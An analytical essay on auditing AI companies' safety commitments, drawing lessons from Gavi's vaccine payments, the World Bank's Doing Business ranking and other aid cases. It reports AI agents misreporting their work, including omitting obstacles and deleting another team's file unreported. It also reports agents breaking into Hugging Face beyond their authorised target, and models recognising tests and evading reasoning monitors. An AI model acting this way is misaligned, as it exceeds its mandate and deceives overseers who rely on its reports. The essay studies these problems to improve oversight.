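Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators in every frontier company and compared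 them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

METR's published reviews are evidence that these ties have not made it uncritical. It said publicly that Anthropic's report was inadequate, its survey weak and its monitoring worse than it looked. Its dependence on access is a stronger concern. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, and nobody can see the criticisms it decided not to make. It would help if the company had to give long notice before ending access and the evaluator could make that public.

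A more formal arrangement is a compliance review, in which an outside party assesses whether a company is following its safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) offers minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive options for who should do the review, what information the reviewer should see and how much to publish. Such reviews are suited to checking whether a company kept its commitments.

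Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to verify companies' safety claims as well as judge their practices against standards. They propose four assurance levels to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Such a scale would distinguish a light review of one internal report from an investigation by people with months of access.

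The Gujarat arrangement could be added to either proposal. A public body would accredit auditors, companies would pay into a common fund, and the body would assign an auditor to each company and have someone else repeat part of the work. The main obstacle is probably a shortage of qualified auditors. Few organisations can test a frontier model properly, and many of the people qualified to do so have worked at AI companies or have friends there. Random assignment achieves little if there are only three candidates, and a strict rule against social ties might exclude all of them. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would ease the shortage a little, since a less specialised team could rerun them.

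Cotra has a more basic doubt about auditing. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are currently too vague to verify or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra argues that outside investigators should therefore produce new evidence, as scientists do, before anyone tries to certify compliance, because the standards do not exist yet. This is a good reason not to accredit anyone yet to certify that a model is safe. It is a weaker objection to accrediting auditors for narrower work, such as checking whether a company made twelve comparisons by the dates it promised, because the commitment itself sets the standard.

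## Guarding against indicator gaming

Gujarat's auditors reported wrong figures because the factories that paid them preferred those figures. Paying auditors differently helps, but even an honest auditor has trouble when money or reputation depends on an indicator, because the people being measured start to game it, which means improving its reported value without making the improvement it is meant to show.

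Two social scientists described the problem in the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it to control something. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it was supposed to monitor. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

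There are usually several ways to raise an indicator, and some are much cheaper than others. Suppose a clinic gets $20 for every vaccinated child it reports. Vaccinating a child in a remote village costs the clinic $15, while falsely recording one as vaccinated costs nothing. Before the payments, nobody gained from a false record, so the register was a decent guide to how many children had been vaccinated. With the payments, the clinic makes $20 from a false record but only $5 from vaccinating a child in the remote village.

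Lying is only one kind of gaming:

| Type | What a clinic might do | What an AI company might do |
|---|---|---|
| False reporting | Record children it never vaccinated | Report a test it never ran |
| Redefinition | Count children after two doses instead of three | Give a release a label that exempts it from a reporting duty |
| Effort moved to what is measured | Neglect malaria patients to vaccinate more children | Train a model to do well on one famous test |
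| Choosing easy cases | Vaccinate only the children who live nearby | Test a model in conditions where it is unlikely to do anything dangerous |

An auditor can catch false reporting by comparing the records with what happened. The other three are harder to catch because every number in the report may be true.

### Gavi's $20 a child

In 2000, Gavi began offering poor countries $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. It relied on the countries' own figures, which clinics reported to health ministries.

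*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim et al., 2008) compared countries' reported vaccination figures with household surveys, in which interviewers ask families about their children's vaccinations. By 2006, the 51 countries receiving payments from Gavi had reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, but the surveys implied 7.4 million (range 5.7 to 9.2 million). Gavi had paid out $290 million, when the survey figures would have justified about $150 million.

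According to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), 39 of the 51 countries overstated their progress, six of them by a factor of four, while eight understated it. Niger and Mali reported that almost every child was vaccinated, but the share in surveys was closer to half.

Lim said the researchers did not know exactly why the figures diverged. Clinics may have kept poor records, or supervisors may have pressed staff to meet targets. But the gap widened when Gavi started paying, even after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends.

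Gavi cannot be responsible for the whole gap. Worldwide, official coverage was 12 percentage points above the survey estimate when Gavi was launched (81% against 69%) and 16 points above it by 2006 (90% against 74%). Lim and colleagues also found large differences during a 1980s vaccination campaign that set targets without paying for each child. This matters for AI companies because they have targets and reputations, even though nobody pays them per safety test.

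Other researchers doubted that the surveys were accurate enough to be treated as the truth. Ruth Levine of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, pointed out that surveys had long given lower figures than official records in both rich and poor countries. Mothers forget injections, while health workers may vaccinate the same child twice in a mass campaign. Levine thought the truth was probably between the two figures. *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008), a post by a colleague at the Center, criticized the statistical methods as opaque and said that mothers' answers were only about 70% consistent from one survey to another. It added that the eight countries that under-reported, and so gave up money, did not appear to be gaming the system.

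These are fair criticisms of the 7.4 million figure. They are weaker against the claim that payments made reporting worse, because mothers presumably forgot injections before 2000 too. Forgetfulness could explain the change only if mothers became more forgetful just as Gavi started paying.

A later study, *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman 2014), supports that claim but gives a smaller figure. It found that Gavi's payments led to an overestimate of coverage of about 5 percent across 41 African countries. That figure is relative to total coverage, while the earlier finding, that countries reported nearly twice as many additional children, is about the increase in coverage, which is what Gavi was paying for. If coverage rises from 66.5% to 70% and the country reports 73.5%, it has overstated its coverage by 5% but claimed double the true increase.

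Sandefur and Glassman found a similar problem in education, where schools misled the government. When African governments replaced school fees with per-pupil grants to schools, the gap between official enrolment figures and survey estimates grew by about 10 percentage points, according to the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*. A false national figure may therefore come from a ministry that is lying to donors or from one that believes false reports from its schools.

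Gavi eventually dropped the scheme and tightened its rules. Fan and McQueston (2014), in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification*, report that countries now had to have their data independently assessed and carry out two household surveys every five years. If the estimates differed by more than 5%, the country had to explain why and plan improvements. The previous year's guidelines had only "encouraged" countries with discrepancies to improve their data. Fan and McQueston were unsure whether the new checks would make reports more accurate or simply expose more errors. Researchers certainly did not stop correcting for the problem: *Measuring routine childhood vaccination coverage in 204 countries and territories, 1980–2019* still adjusted for bias in countries' reports. (Whether Gavi's money led to more vaccinations is a separate question.)

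### A ranking changed by its own publisher

In the World Bank's Doing Business report, the problem was the people who compiled the figures, rather than the people who submitted them, as with Gavi. The report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a business, and governments cared a great deal about their rank.

In October 2017, World Bank staff finished a draft of *Doing Business 2018* that ranked China 85th, down from 78th. The Bank was trying to raise capital from its member countries at the time, and Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about their ranking. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), lawyers whom the Bank hired to investigate, describe what happened next in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

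Aides to the Bank's president asked the team to recalculate China's score with Hong Kong included, which would have ranked China 70th. Managers rejected this for political reasons. They then considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores instead of an average, but the same rule would have raised other countries' scores too. Finally, a small group looked for individual data points that someone could reasonably question. They changed three, which raised China's score by nearly a point and returned China to 78th place in the published report.

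The investigators blamed pressure from the president's office and from Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive. *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes Georgieva as disagreeing "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. The investigators did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. The investigators also found improper changes to other countries' data in the 2020 edition, and the World Bank ended the report in September 2021 (World Bank 2021).

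An auditor might have approved some of those changes. Experts disagreed about one of the Chinese laws, so giving China more credit for it was defensible on its own. The evidence of manipulation was that staff reopened the scores after seeing the ranking and looked for changes that would help one country. Anyone who scores AI companies should therefore keep a public log of every score changed after the first draft.

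The Bank also sold advice to governments, some of it on how to do better in the ranking. Most of the employees interviewed brought up this conflict of interest. A firm that rates AI companies and also sells them safety services would have the same conflict.

### When paying for visits made reports more honest

A recent experiment in Pakistan complicates the argument that nobody should ever attach money to a self-reported number. Khan and Mustafi (2026), in *Time, incentives, and the integrity of frontline health data*, studied health workers who visit households and report their visits to a supervisor. Independent auditors then went to a random sample of the households and could not confirm about 35% of the reported visits.

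Most of the false reports came late in the week. About 10% of Monday's reports were false, compared with 27% on Wednesday and 65% on Saturday, just before the deadline. Khan and Mustafi think workers put off their visits, ended up with more than they could finish and invented the rest.

They tested this on 175 workers who were especially inclined to put things off. One group received the usual flat bonus for submitting a report, another received a constant payment for each reported visit, and a third received more per visit early in the week than late. Expected pay was about the same in all three groups. With the constant payment, the share of false reports late in the week fell from 56% to between 42% and 45% (the summary and the main text differ). Workers also made about four more real visits a week, on top of roughly 26.

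Payment per reported visit reduced false reporting, although the workers could have earned the same money by inventing visits. This is probably because these workers were mostly short of time, and regular pay gave them a reason to do the work before it piled up. Gavi's payments went to governments, which had different reasons for reporting high figures. The experiment also lasted only a week, and workers who learned over several months that nobody checked before paying them might behave differently. Even with the improvement, over two-fifths of the late reports were false.

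If an AI company owes twelve safety comparisons by 31 December and signs nine of them in the last week, the auditor should check those nine most closely. Spreading the deadlines over the year would probably help too.

### Gaming in AI safety

Some of these types of gaming are easier to find in AI than others. Deliberate false reporting is hard for outsiders to document, and a false figure may be an honest mistake, as when Anthropic counted missing survey answers as negative ones.

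AI agents now do much of the work at AI companies, which makes them another possible source of false reports. In November 2026, OpenAI found that its new GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. Like the education ministries that believed their schools, a company could publish a false result without any of its employees lying if the agents running its safety tests left out the failures.

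Redefinition is better documented. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card and told the news site TechCrunch that this was because the release was "experimental". It published a card some weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Both labels may have been sincere, but each company chose the label that determined whether it had to report. A better rule would depend on a fact that relabeling cannot change, such as whether the public can use the model.

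The clearest example of choosing easy cases comes from a ranking of ability, not safety. In April 2025, Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model's high position on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The version on the site had been tuned for conversation and was not the one Meta released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before the launch. Even if all 27 had been equally good, their scores would have differed by luck, and the highest would on average have been about two standard deviations above the mean. If luck typically moved a score by ten points, publishing only the highest would add about twenty. A company could do the same with a safety test by running it many times and publishing only the best result, so a monitor should ask how many times it was run.

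Benchmark footnotes can hide similar choices. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, accuses OpenAI of playing word games in the footnotes to GPT-6.2's record scores. It contrasts the scores with complaints from early users, one of whom called the model very unstable.

With tests for dangerous abilities, companies have the opposite incentive, because a low score can spare them from having to add safeguards. A company can easily get a low score by testing weakly, for example by giving the model little computing power, which AISI found can change the result. An outsider has trouble telling whether a low score comes from a weak test or a safe model. As a sensible precaution, OpenAI counts a model's refusal to answer a dangerous question in a biology test as a correct answer, according to *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes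 Next*. The score is then an upper estimate of what the model could do if someone got past its refusals.

Effort moved to what is measured is the hardest type of gaming to judge, because improving on a good test is partly the point of having one. After its agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The new model may be much safer, or it may have learned to avoid this one kind of misbehaviour, which OpenAI knew it would be judged on. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post, raises the possibility that the model was faking.

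### Models that recognise the test

Aid workers know that a clinic tidies up when it expects an inspector, but the inspection does not change how well its vaccines work. An AI model, however, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, even if everyone at the company wants an honest result. The nearest precedent is probably the Volkswagen diesel cars that ran more cleanly in the laboratory than on the road, but engineers had to program them to do that.

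OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reproduces this finding and adds that the earlier model already recognised many tests, sometimes without saying so. According to Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw signs of recognition in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch* reports a figure of 99.72% for GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's older tests. The two percentages come from different tests, so they do not show that models are getting worse at recognising evaluations.

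A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose, as a bad case, that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it would in real use:

measured rate of misbehaviour = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If the true rate is 10%, an invented figure, the tests would give these results:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Measured rate |
|---|---|
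| None | 10% |
| 41.1% | 5.9% |
| 99.72% | 0.03% |

In the last row, testers would need to run more than 3,000 tests to expect a single failure, even though the model would misbehave in one real task out of ten. A score of 0% may therefore be very weak evidence of how the model behaves in real tasks, unless the testers also know how often it recognised that it was being tested.

A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, and recognition can also make it look worse. For example, a model that thinks a hacking exercise is only a game may break rules it would respect in real use. Testers cannot assume that such errors cancel out those that make a model look better. They also miss any recognition that a model does not reveal, and the system card reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

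OpenAI has responded by making tests more like ordinary use. Its method, Deployment Simulation, recreates the conditions in which people will use a model to predict how often problems will occur after release. Digital Today reports that the method sharply reduced how often models recognised that they were being tested. OpenAI said that the predictions were mostly accurate and that only one problem was at least ten times more or less common than predicted. The results are encouraging mainly because OpenAI compared its predictions with what happened after release, much as Lim and colleagues compared clinic reports with surveys. This check works less well for rare disasters, because it would require waiting for them to happen.

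### Which remedies help

Surprise audits are most useful against false reporting and against temporary improvements made for an inspection. In Pakistan, auditors would expect one in ten of the visits reported for Mondays to be false, compared with six or seven in ten for Saturdays. Even if they concentrate on Saturdays, they should check some Monday visits, or workers could learn to date false reports to Mondays. Someone auditing an AI company could pick a past date at random and ask for that day's test logs, or use an ordinary customer account to check whether a released model's safeguards work. But nobody can make an unannounced visit to an AI company without its permission, so the company has to agree to such visits in advance, and an ordinary account gives no access to unreleased models.

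Independent measurement is a stronger safeguard because it can also expose easy cases and weak tests. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test about evading safety screening in which an early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests. Versions with all their safeguards on always refused. SecureBio told OpenAI about the result, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without those filters.

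That is a real improvement, but the second score is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI knew by then which behaviour SecureBio was measuring. Testers in this position should hold back some questions and use them only after the fix. Public rankings have the same problem. Faisal reports that Gray Swan, an AI safety firm, launched a tracker in December 2026 in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Companies now have a reason to train for the cheating test's 25 scenarios, so the first results are probably the most informative unless Gray Swan keeps replacing the scenarios.

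Using several indicators helps if improving one by cheating would make another look worse. A clinic that reports vaccinations it never gave will have too many vaccine doses left in the fridge. An AI company can make its model refuse more dangerous requests by making it refuse nearly everything, so a monitor should also measure how often it refuses harmless ones. Adding more indicators of the same kind helps little, since a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the others. But a broad set can catch side effects. GPT-6.2's scores were similar to its predecessor's on most alignment tests, and a monitor who had looked only at those would have missed that the model was leaving obstacles out of its reports.

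Levine suggested that Gavi consider penalties for persistent gaming. Whether a penalty deters anyone depends on the chance of getting caught. For the clinic that earns $20 per reported child, the average gain from one false entry is:

20 × (1 − chance of detection) − penalty × chance of detection

If auditors detect 5% of false entries, the penalty has to exceed $380 before cheating loses money, but if they detect half, it only has to exceed $20. Better detection therefore reduces the penalty needed, which is useful for AI because governments may be unwilling to impose very large ones. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not deter a company that expected to earn $50 million by breaking its framework, even if the company was sure to be caught, though the publicity might.

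A penalty for every discrepancy would also punish honest mistakes. The eight countries that under-reported to Gavi had nothing to gain from their errors, and the survey estimate for all 51 countries could have been off by almost a quarter in either direction. The margin before a penalty applies should be at least as wide as the uncertainty in the independent measurement. For AI safety tests, that margin may have to be very wide at first. It therefore makes sense to start by requiring a written explanation, as Gavi did in 2014, and to penalize only companies that cannot explain the gap or keep producing it.

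## Finding out whether the commitment changed anything

Suppose an auditor confirms that a company kept its commitment and that its safeguards really did become harder to defeat. They might have improved just as much without the commitment, because customers were asking for it or because the company had already planned the work. Attribution means establishing how much of a change the action caused:

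effect = what happened − what would have happened without the action

Nobody can observe the second term, the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it.

A company can keep a commitment without changing anything. It may have promised something it was going to do anyway, or it may pay for the promised work by cutting similar work elsewhere, for example by hiring outside testers and dismissing its own. Aid economists call the second problem fungibility, and it matters in aid for vaccines.

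### Three estimates of what Gavi achieved

In 2014 Gavi said it had helped to immunise an additional 440 million children since 2000. Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates* that if Gavi meant it had caused all of this, it was assuming that vaccination rates would otherwise have stayed at their 2000 level. Economists have tried at least three better ways of estimating what would have happened anyway.

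One way to find out whether Gavi's vaccine funding changed anything is to compare eligible countries with similar ineligible ones over time. If vaccine coverage rose by 20 percentage points in the eligible countries and by 8 in the others, the estimated effect would be 12 points. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* (Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon, 2019) compared 51 eligible countries with 37 ineligible ones from 1995 to 2016. It found that Gavi raised coverage of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough by 12 percentage points (range 6.6 to 17.5) and measles coverage by about 9. It also found about 12 fewer deaths under age five per 1,000 births.

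This method assumes that coverage in the two groups would have moved in parallel without Gavi. Jaupart and his colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' trends in the late 1990s, before Gavi existed. But the poorest countries may have received other help after 2000, and the method would count the effect of that help as Gavi's. When the researchers adjusted for schooling, urbanisation and political rights, the estimate fell from 12 points to 7.

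Dykstra and her colleagues used Gavi's income limit to test whether its aid raised vaccination coverage. Gavi initially helped only countries whose 1998 national income was $1,000 per person or less. Bolivia, at $1,010, had to wait until its income fell to $990. A country at $1,010 is hardly different from one at $990, so if coverage is much higher just below the limit than just above it, Gavi is probably the reason.

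The researchers found almost no jump for the cheap vaccines that most countries already used. Gavi often supplied nearly all the doses a country needed, so governments that kept buying their own would have had a surplus, and many evidently bought less. In eligible countries, governments' own spending on immunisation fell from about 16 cents per person a year in 2006–10 to 9 cents in 2012, while spending from other sources rose. For some newer and more expensive vaccines, the researchers found signs of a large effect, but its statistical significance depended on the method.

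The third approach uses the fact that Gavi began supporting different vaccines in different countries at different times. Shastry and Tortorice (2021), in *Effective Foreign Aid*, illustrate it with Senegal and Niger. Gavi began funding a measles vaccine in Senegal in 2013 but did not fund one in Niger until 2019. It funded the tuberculosis vaccine, BCG, in neither. Between 2011 and 2015, measles coverage rose by 5.6 points in Senegal and 7.4 in Niger, while BCG coverage rose by 1.8 and 7.4. The same four numbers can give three different answers:

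| Comparison | Calculation | Estimated effect on measles coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Senegal before and after | 5.6 | +5.6 points |
| Senegal against Niger | 5.6 − 7.4 | −1.8 points |
| Measles against BCG, in Senegal against Niger | (5.6 − 1.8) − (7.4 − 7.4) | +3.8 points |

The second comparison makes Gavi look harmful, probably because something else was raising all vaccination in Niger. The third corrects for this by using BCG to measure the general trend in each country's vaccination. Across many such comparisons, Shastry and Tortorice found an average gain of 3 points, and gains of 10 to 20 points for two new vaccines, against pneumococcal disease and rotavirus. They estimate that Gavi saved 825,000 to 3.3 million lives by 2019.

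The results differ partly because the studies cover different countries. The eligible countries near the income limit were the richest that Gavi helped, so they needed free vaccines least. Jaupart and colleagues add that there are too few of these countries to detect a modest effect. Another possible reason is that Gavi also helped lower vaccine prices for countries just above the limit, which would make countries on either side of it look more alike.

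The studies also measure different effects. Comparing eligible countries with others includes the benefits of better clinics and fridges, which help with every vaccine, in Gavi's effect. The comparison with BCG removes these benefits along with those unrelated to Gavi. Gavi's payments encouraged false reports, and if these survived in the international coverage figures, the 12-point estimate would be too high. Shastry and Tortorice consider the estimate of 12 fewer deaths per 1,000 births unexpectedly large, and suspect that death rates were already falling faster in eligible countries. Jaupart's team tested for this and found no sign of it.

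Gavi probably increased vaccination, mostly with new vaccines that poor countries could not otherwise afford. Its free supplies of old, cheap vaccines seem to have changed little in the better-off countries, even though Gavi delivered what it promised.

### Why AI rarely allows such comparisons

These studies covered dozens of countries. Suppose there are only four similar AI companies and two of them sign a pledge. Both signatories would improve more than both of the others by luck one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two companies out of four. With ten signatories among twenty companies, every signatory would improve more than every other company by luck about once in 185,000 times.

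A cut-off does not help much either. California's safety law places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold somewhat similar to Gavi's income limit, but there may be only one or two developers near it. Staggered timing is also less useful than it was for Gavi, because companies choose when to sign, and one may sign a pledge precisely because it has just finished the work. Gavi's timing depended partly on vaccine shortages and changes in international health advice, which had little to do with how well a country was going to do.

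There is also no untreated group, because companies that have signed nothing can still read signatories' frameworks and hire their staff. All the companies have also come under several new pressures, including the EU's rules, California's law and the publicity after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If a company tested its models more thoroughly in 2026 than in 2024, any of these could be the reason.

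The comparison between measles and BCG may be the easiest to adapt. A monitor could compare a risk that a company's framework covers with one it leaves out. If the framework covered biological weapons but not political manipulation, and the company's tests for biological weapons improved much more, the framework may have helped. But companies probably put the risks they were already most worried about into their frameworks.

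The White House study found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, scored higher on the voluntary commitments than other companies, but this comparison cannot show that the forum caused the difference. At the end of 2024, the study's cutoff for evidence, the forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six were among the first seven companies to sign the commitments, and four of them founded the forum five days after signing. The forum may have helped its members by spreading good practice, but their higher scores probably reflect what the early signatories were already doing more than anything the forum did. The study also cannot show what the commitments achieved, because every company in it had signed them.

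A better test of the forum would be to score Amazon and Meta before and after they joined in 2024, and compare the change with that of companies that stayed out. This would remove the two companies' starting advantage from the comparison, though two is still a very small sample.

### Mayne's contribution analysis

John Mayne, an evaluator who had worked in Canada's national audit office, developed contribution analysis around 2000 for programmes that have no comparison group. It asks whether the programme made a difference alongside other causes, without trying to calculate how much. Suppose the invented company from the logframe promised to strengthen its safeguards, and the time needed to defeat them rose from 10 hours to 40. Mayne's six steps would go roughly like this:

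1. Define the question. Did the promise help to produce the extra 30 hours, and what else could have?
2. Write the theory of change, with its assumptions and the rival explanations. Perhaps the promise led executives to hire more safety engineers, who built better filters. Or perhaps a large customer demanded the filters.
3. Collect the evidence that already exists on each link, such as budgets, hiring dates and test results.
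4. Write down the most believable account of what happened, and ask critics to find its weak points. They might notice that the company hired the engineers before it made the promise.
5. Look for new evidence on those weak points, for example by interviewing whoever approved the hiring.
6. Revise the account, and repeat the earlier steps if it is still weak.

Mayne thought it reasonable to say a programme had contributed if its theory was plausible, it did what it planned, the evidence supported the links, and the analyst had dealt with the other main influences. In this example, the company might show that it approved the new posts a week after making the promise and that the customer asked for better filters only once they existed.

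The method has serious weaknesses. An analyst cannot use it to tell whether the promise was responsible for 25 of the extra hours or for two. An analyst who wants a good result can choose weak rival explanations that are easy to rule out, and nobody can test an explanation that nobody thought of. People are also good at making a sequence of events sound inevitable afterwards. It helps if a critic of the company lists the rival explanations, and if the analyst states before looking at the evidence what would count against the preferred explanation.

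### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on how it described its own work (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026).

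Shelving Astra 6.1 could be an example of a safety standard working as intended. OpenAI had said in August that it was strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that an Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its safety framework. Shelving the model also hurt OpenAI's business. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it happened just before OpenAI's developer conference, that some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

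But there are several rival explanations. Jackson expects some people to say that OpenAI was trying to make its technology sound powerful. A legal motive is also plausible, because internal tests showing that a model exceeds its authority would be very awkward evidence if the model later caused damage. The hardest explanation to rule out is that the model was a bad product. Customers do not want an agent that ignores their instructions and then misreports what it did, so a company with no safety commitments might also have shelved it.

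Some kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations:

| Evidence | Would point to the safety standard | Would point to another motive |
|---|---|---|
| The pass mark | Someone wrote it down before the tests | Nobody wrote it down until the results were in |
| The first objection | Safety staff asked to stop the release | Lawyers or sales staff asked first |
| Early customers | They liked the model | They complained about it |
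| Other models | Every model released since met the same mark | OpenAI released a model with similar or worse scores |

The last row is the easiest for OpenAI to settle. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, although that model omitted obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did in two tests. One of Jain's two reasons for stopping GPT-6.1 was how the model described its work. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 at this. If OpenAI published all three models' scores on the same tests, the pass mark, and the date the pass mark was set, outsiders could tell whether it had applied the standard consistently.

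Evidence is useful here only if one explanation makes it more likely than another does. In terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the safety standard decided ÷ chance of it if something else did)

Suppose an auditor starts with a 50% probability that the safety standard decided the matter. OpenAI would probably give safety as its reason either way, say 95% of the time if it were true and 80% if it were not, so Jain's statement would raise the probability only to 54%. Now suppose the auditor instead finds a pass mark dated before the tests and a result below it. If the chance of finding these is 80% when the standard decided the matter and 10% when it did not, the probability would rise from 50% to 89%. These figures are invented, but they show why one dated document can be stronger evidence than a detailed public explanation.

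Based on the public evidence, the test results probably contributed to OpenAI's decision, but we can't yet say that a published commitment did. It is also unclear how much the decision reduced risk. According to Jackson, OpenAI plans to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. Cancelling a release also does little to prevent incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which agents carried out during a test inside the company.

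### Six weeks of delay, or three days

Anthropic's delay to its next training run shows that an output can be far from its intended outcome. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, that the start moved from November to January.

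An auditor could verify the six-week delay from the computing cluster's logs. The intended outcome, a later arrival of dangerous capabilities, is much harder to estimate. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated it using its own model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

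The main reason is that Anthropic did not stop its research. A calculation much cruder than the group's own model illustrates this. Suppose the new model will make research 6% faster than the old one. Researchers have to use the old model for the 42 days of the delay, so they lose 6% of 42 days' progress, or about two and a half days. If the new model would make research 30% faster, they would lose nearly 13 days. The answer therefore depends heavily on how much each new model speeds up research, which nobody knows very precisely.

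The estimate also assumes that Anthropic would otherwise have started in November. If it had been short of chips, for example, the run might have started in January anyway, and the announcement would have changed nothing. The estimate also depends on what Anthropic does with the idle computing power, because using it for other experiments would recover some of the lost progress. Finally, it depends on whether dangerous capabilities count only at Anthropic or at any company. If another company reaches them first, a delay at Anthropic may not postpone them at all, unless competitors take the opportunity to slow down too.

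*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes strong competitive pressure against slowing down alone. A company that delays and does not suffer for it may weaken that pressure. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after Amodei's announcement, though a single morning's share price has many causes. A model that treats competitors' plans as fixed would leave out any effect of the delay on those plans.

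Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The AI Futures Project also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, so readers might worry that it has a reason to make a six-week delay look feeble. However, others can run its model and change the assumptions, which counts in the group's favour. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used it to study a different proposal, under which companies would wait 60 days before using each new model for their own research. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people.) They found a delay of about four months, twice as long as the wait, because the wait would apply again with each new model. Both results could share the same mistake because they come from the same model, but the contrast suggests that the number of days a company waits is a poor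 measure of how much time it gains.

The forecast also leaves out much of the delay's purpose, which was to give Anthropic time to improve security and alignment. Six weeks of good work on these could matter more than postponing the danger by three days. A monitor can check for this work without a forecast by comparing the protections in place when Anthropic announced the delay with those in place when training starts in January. If Anthropic has added nothing beyond what it already planned to add by then, the delay achieved very little.

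## Keeping the reporting burden below its value

A monitor who followed all the advice so far would ask an AI company for signed threshold comparisons, test logs, dated pass marks and every version of its safety cases. Each request is reasonable on its own, but together they take a lot of time from the people who understand the company's models best and could otherwise be making them safer. Aid workers have complained about similar reporting burdens for decades.

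### How reporting turns into box-ticking

Suppose eight donors fund a charity's clinics, and each asks 25 questions every three months. The charity then has 200 questions to answer. At two hours each, they take up most of one employee's time. (The figures are invented.)

No single donor sees this total, and forms tend to grow. Adding a question takes a donor almost no effort because the charity does the work, while an official who drops one may be blamed if the missing figure later matters.

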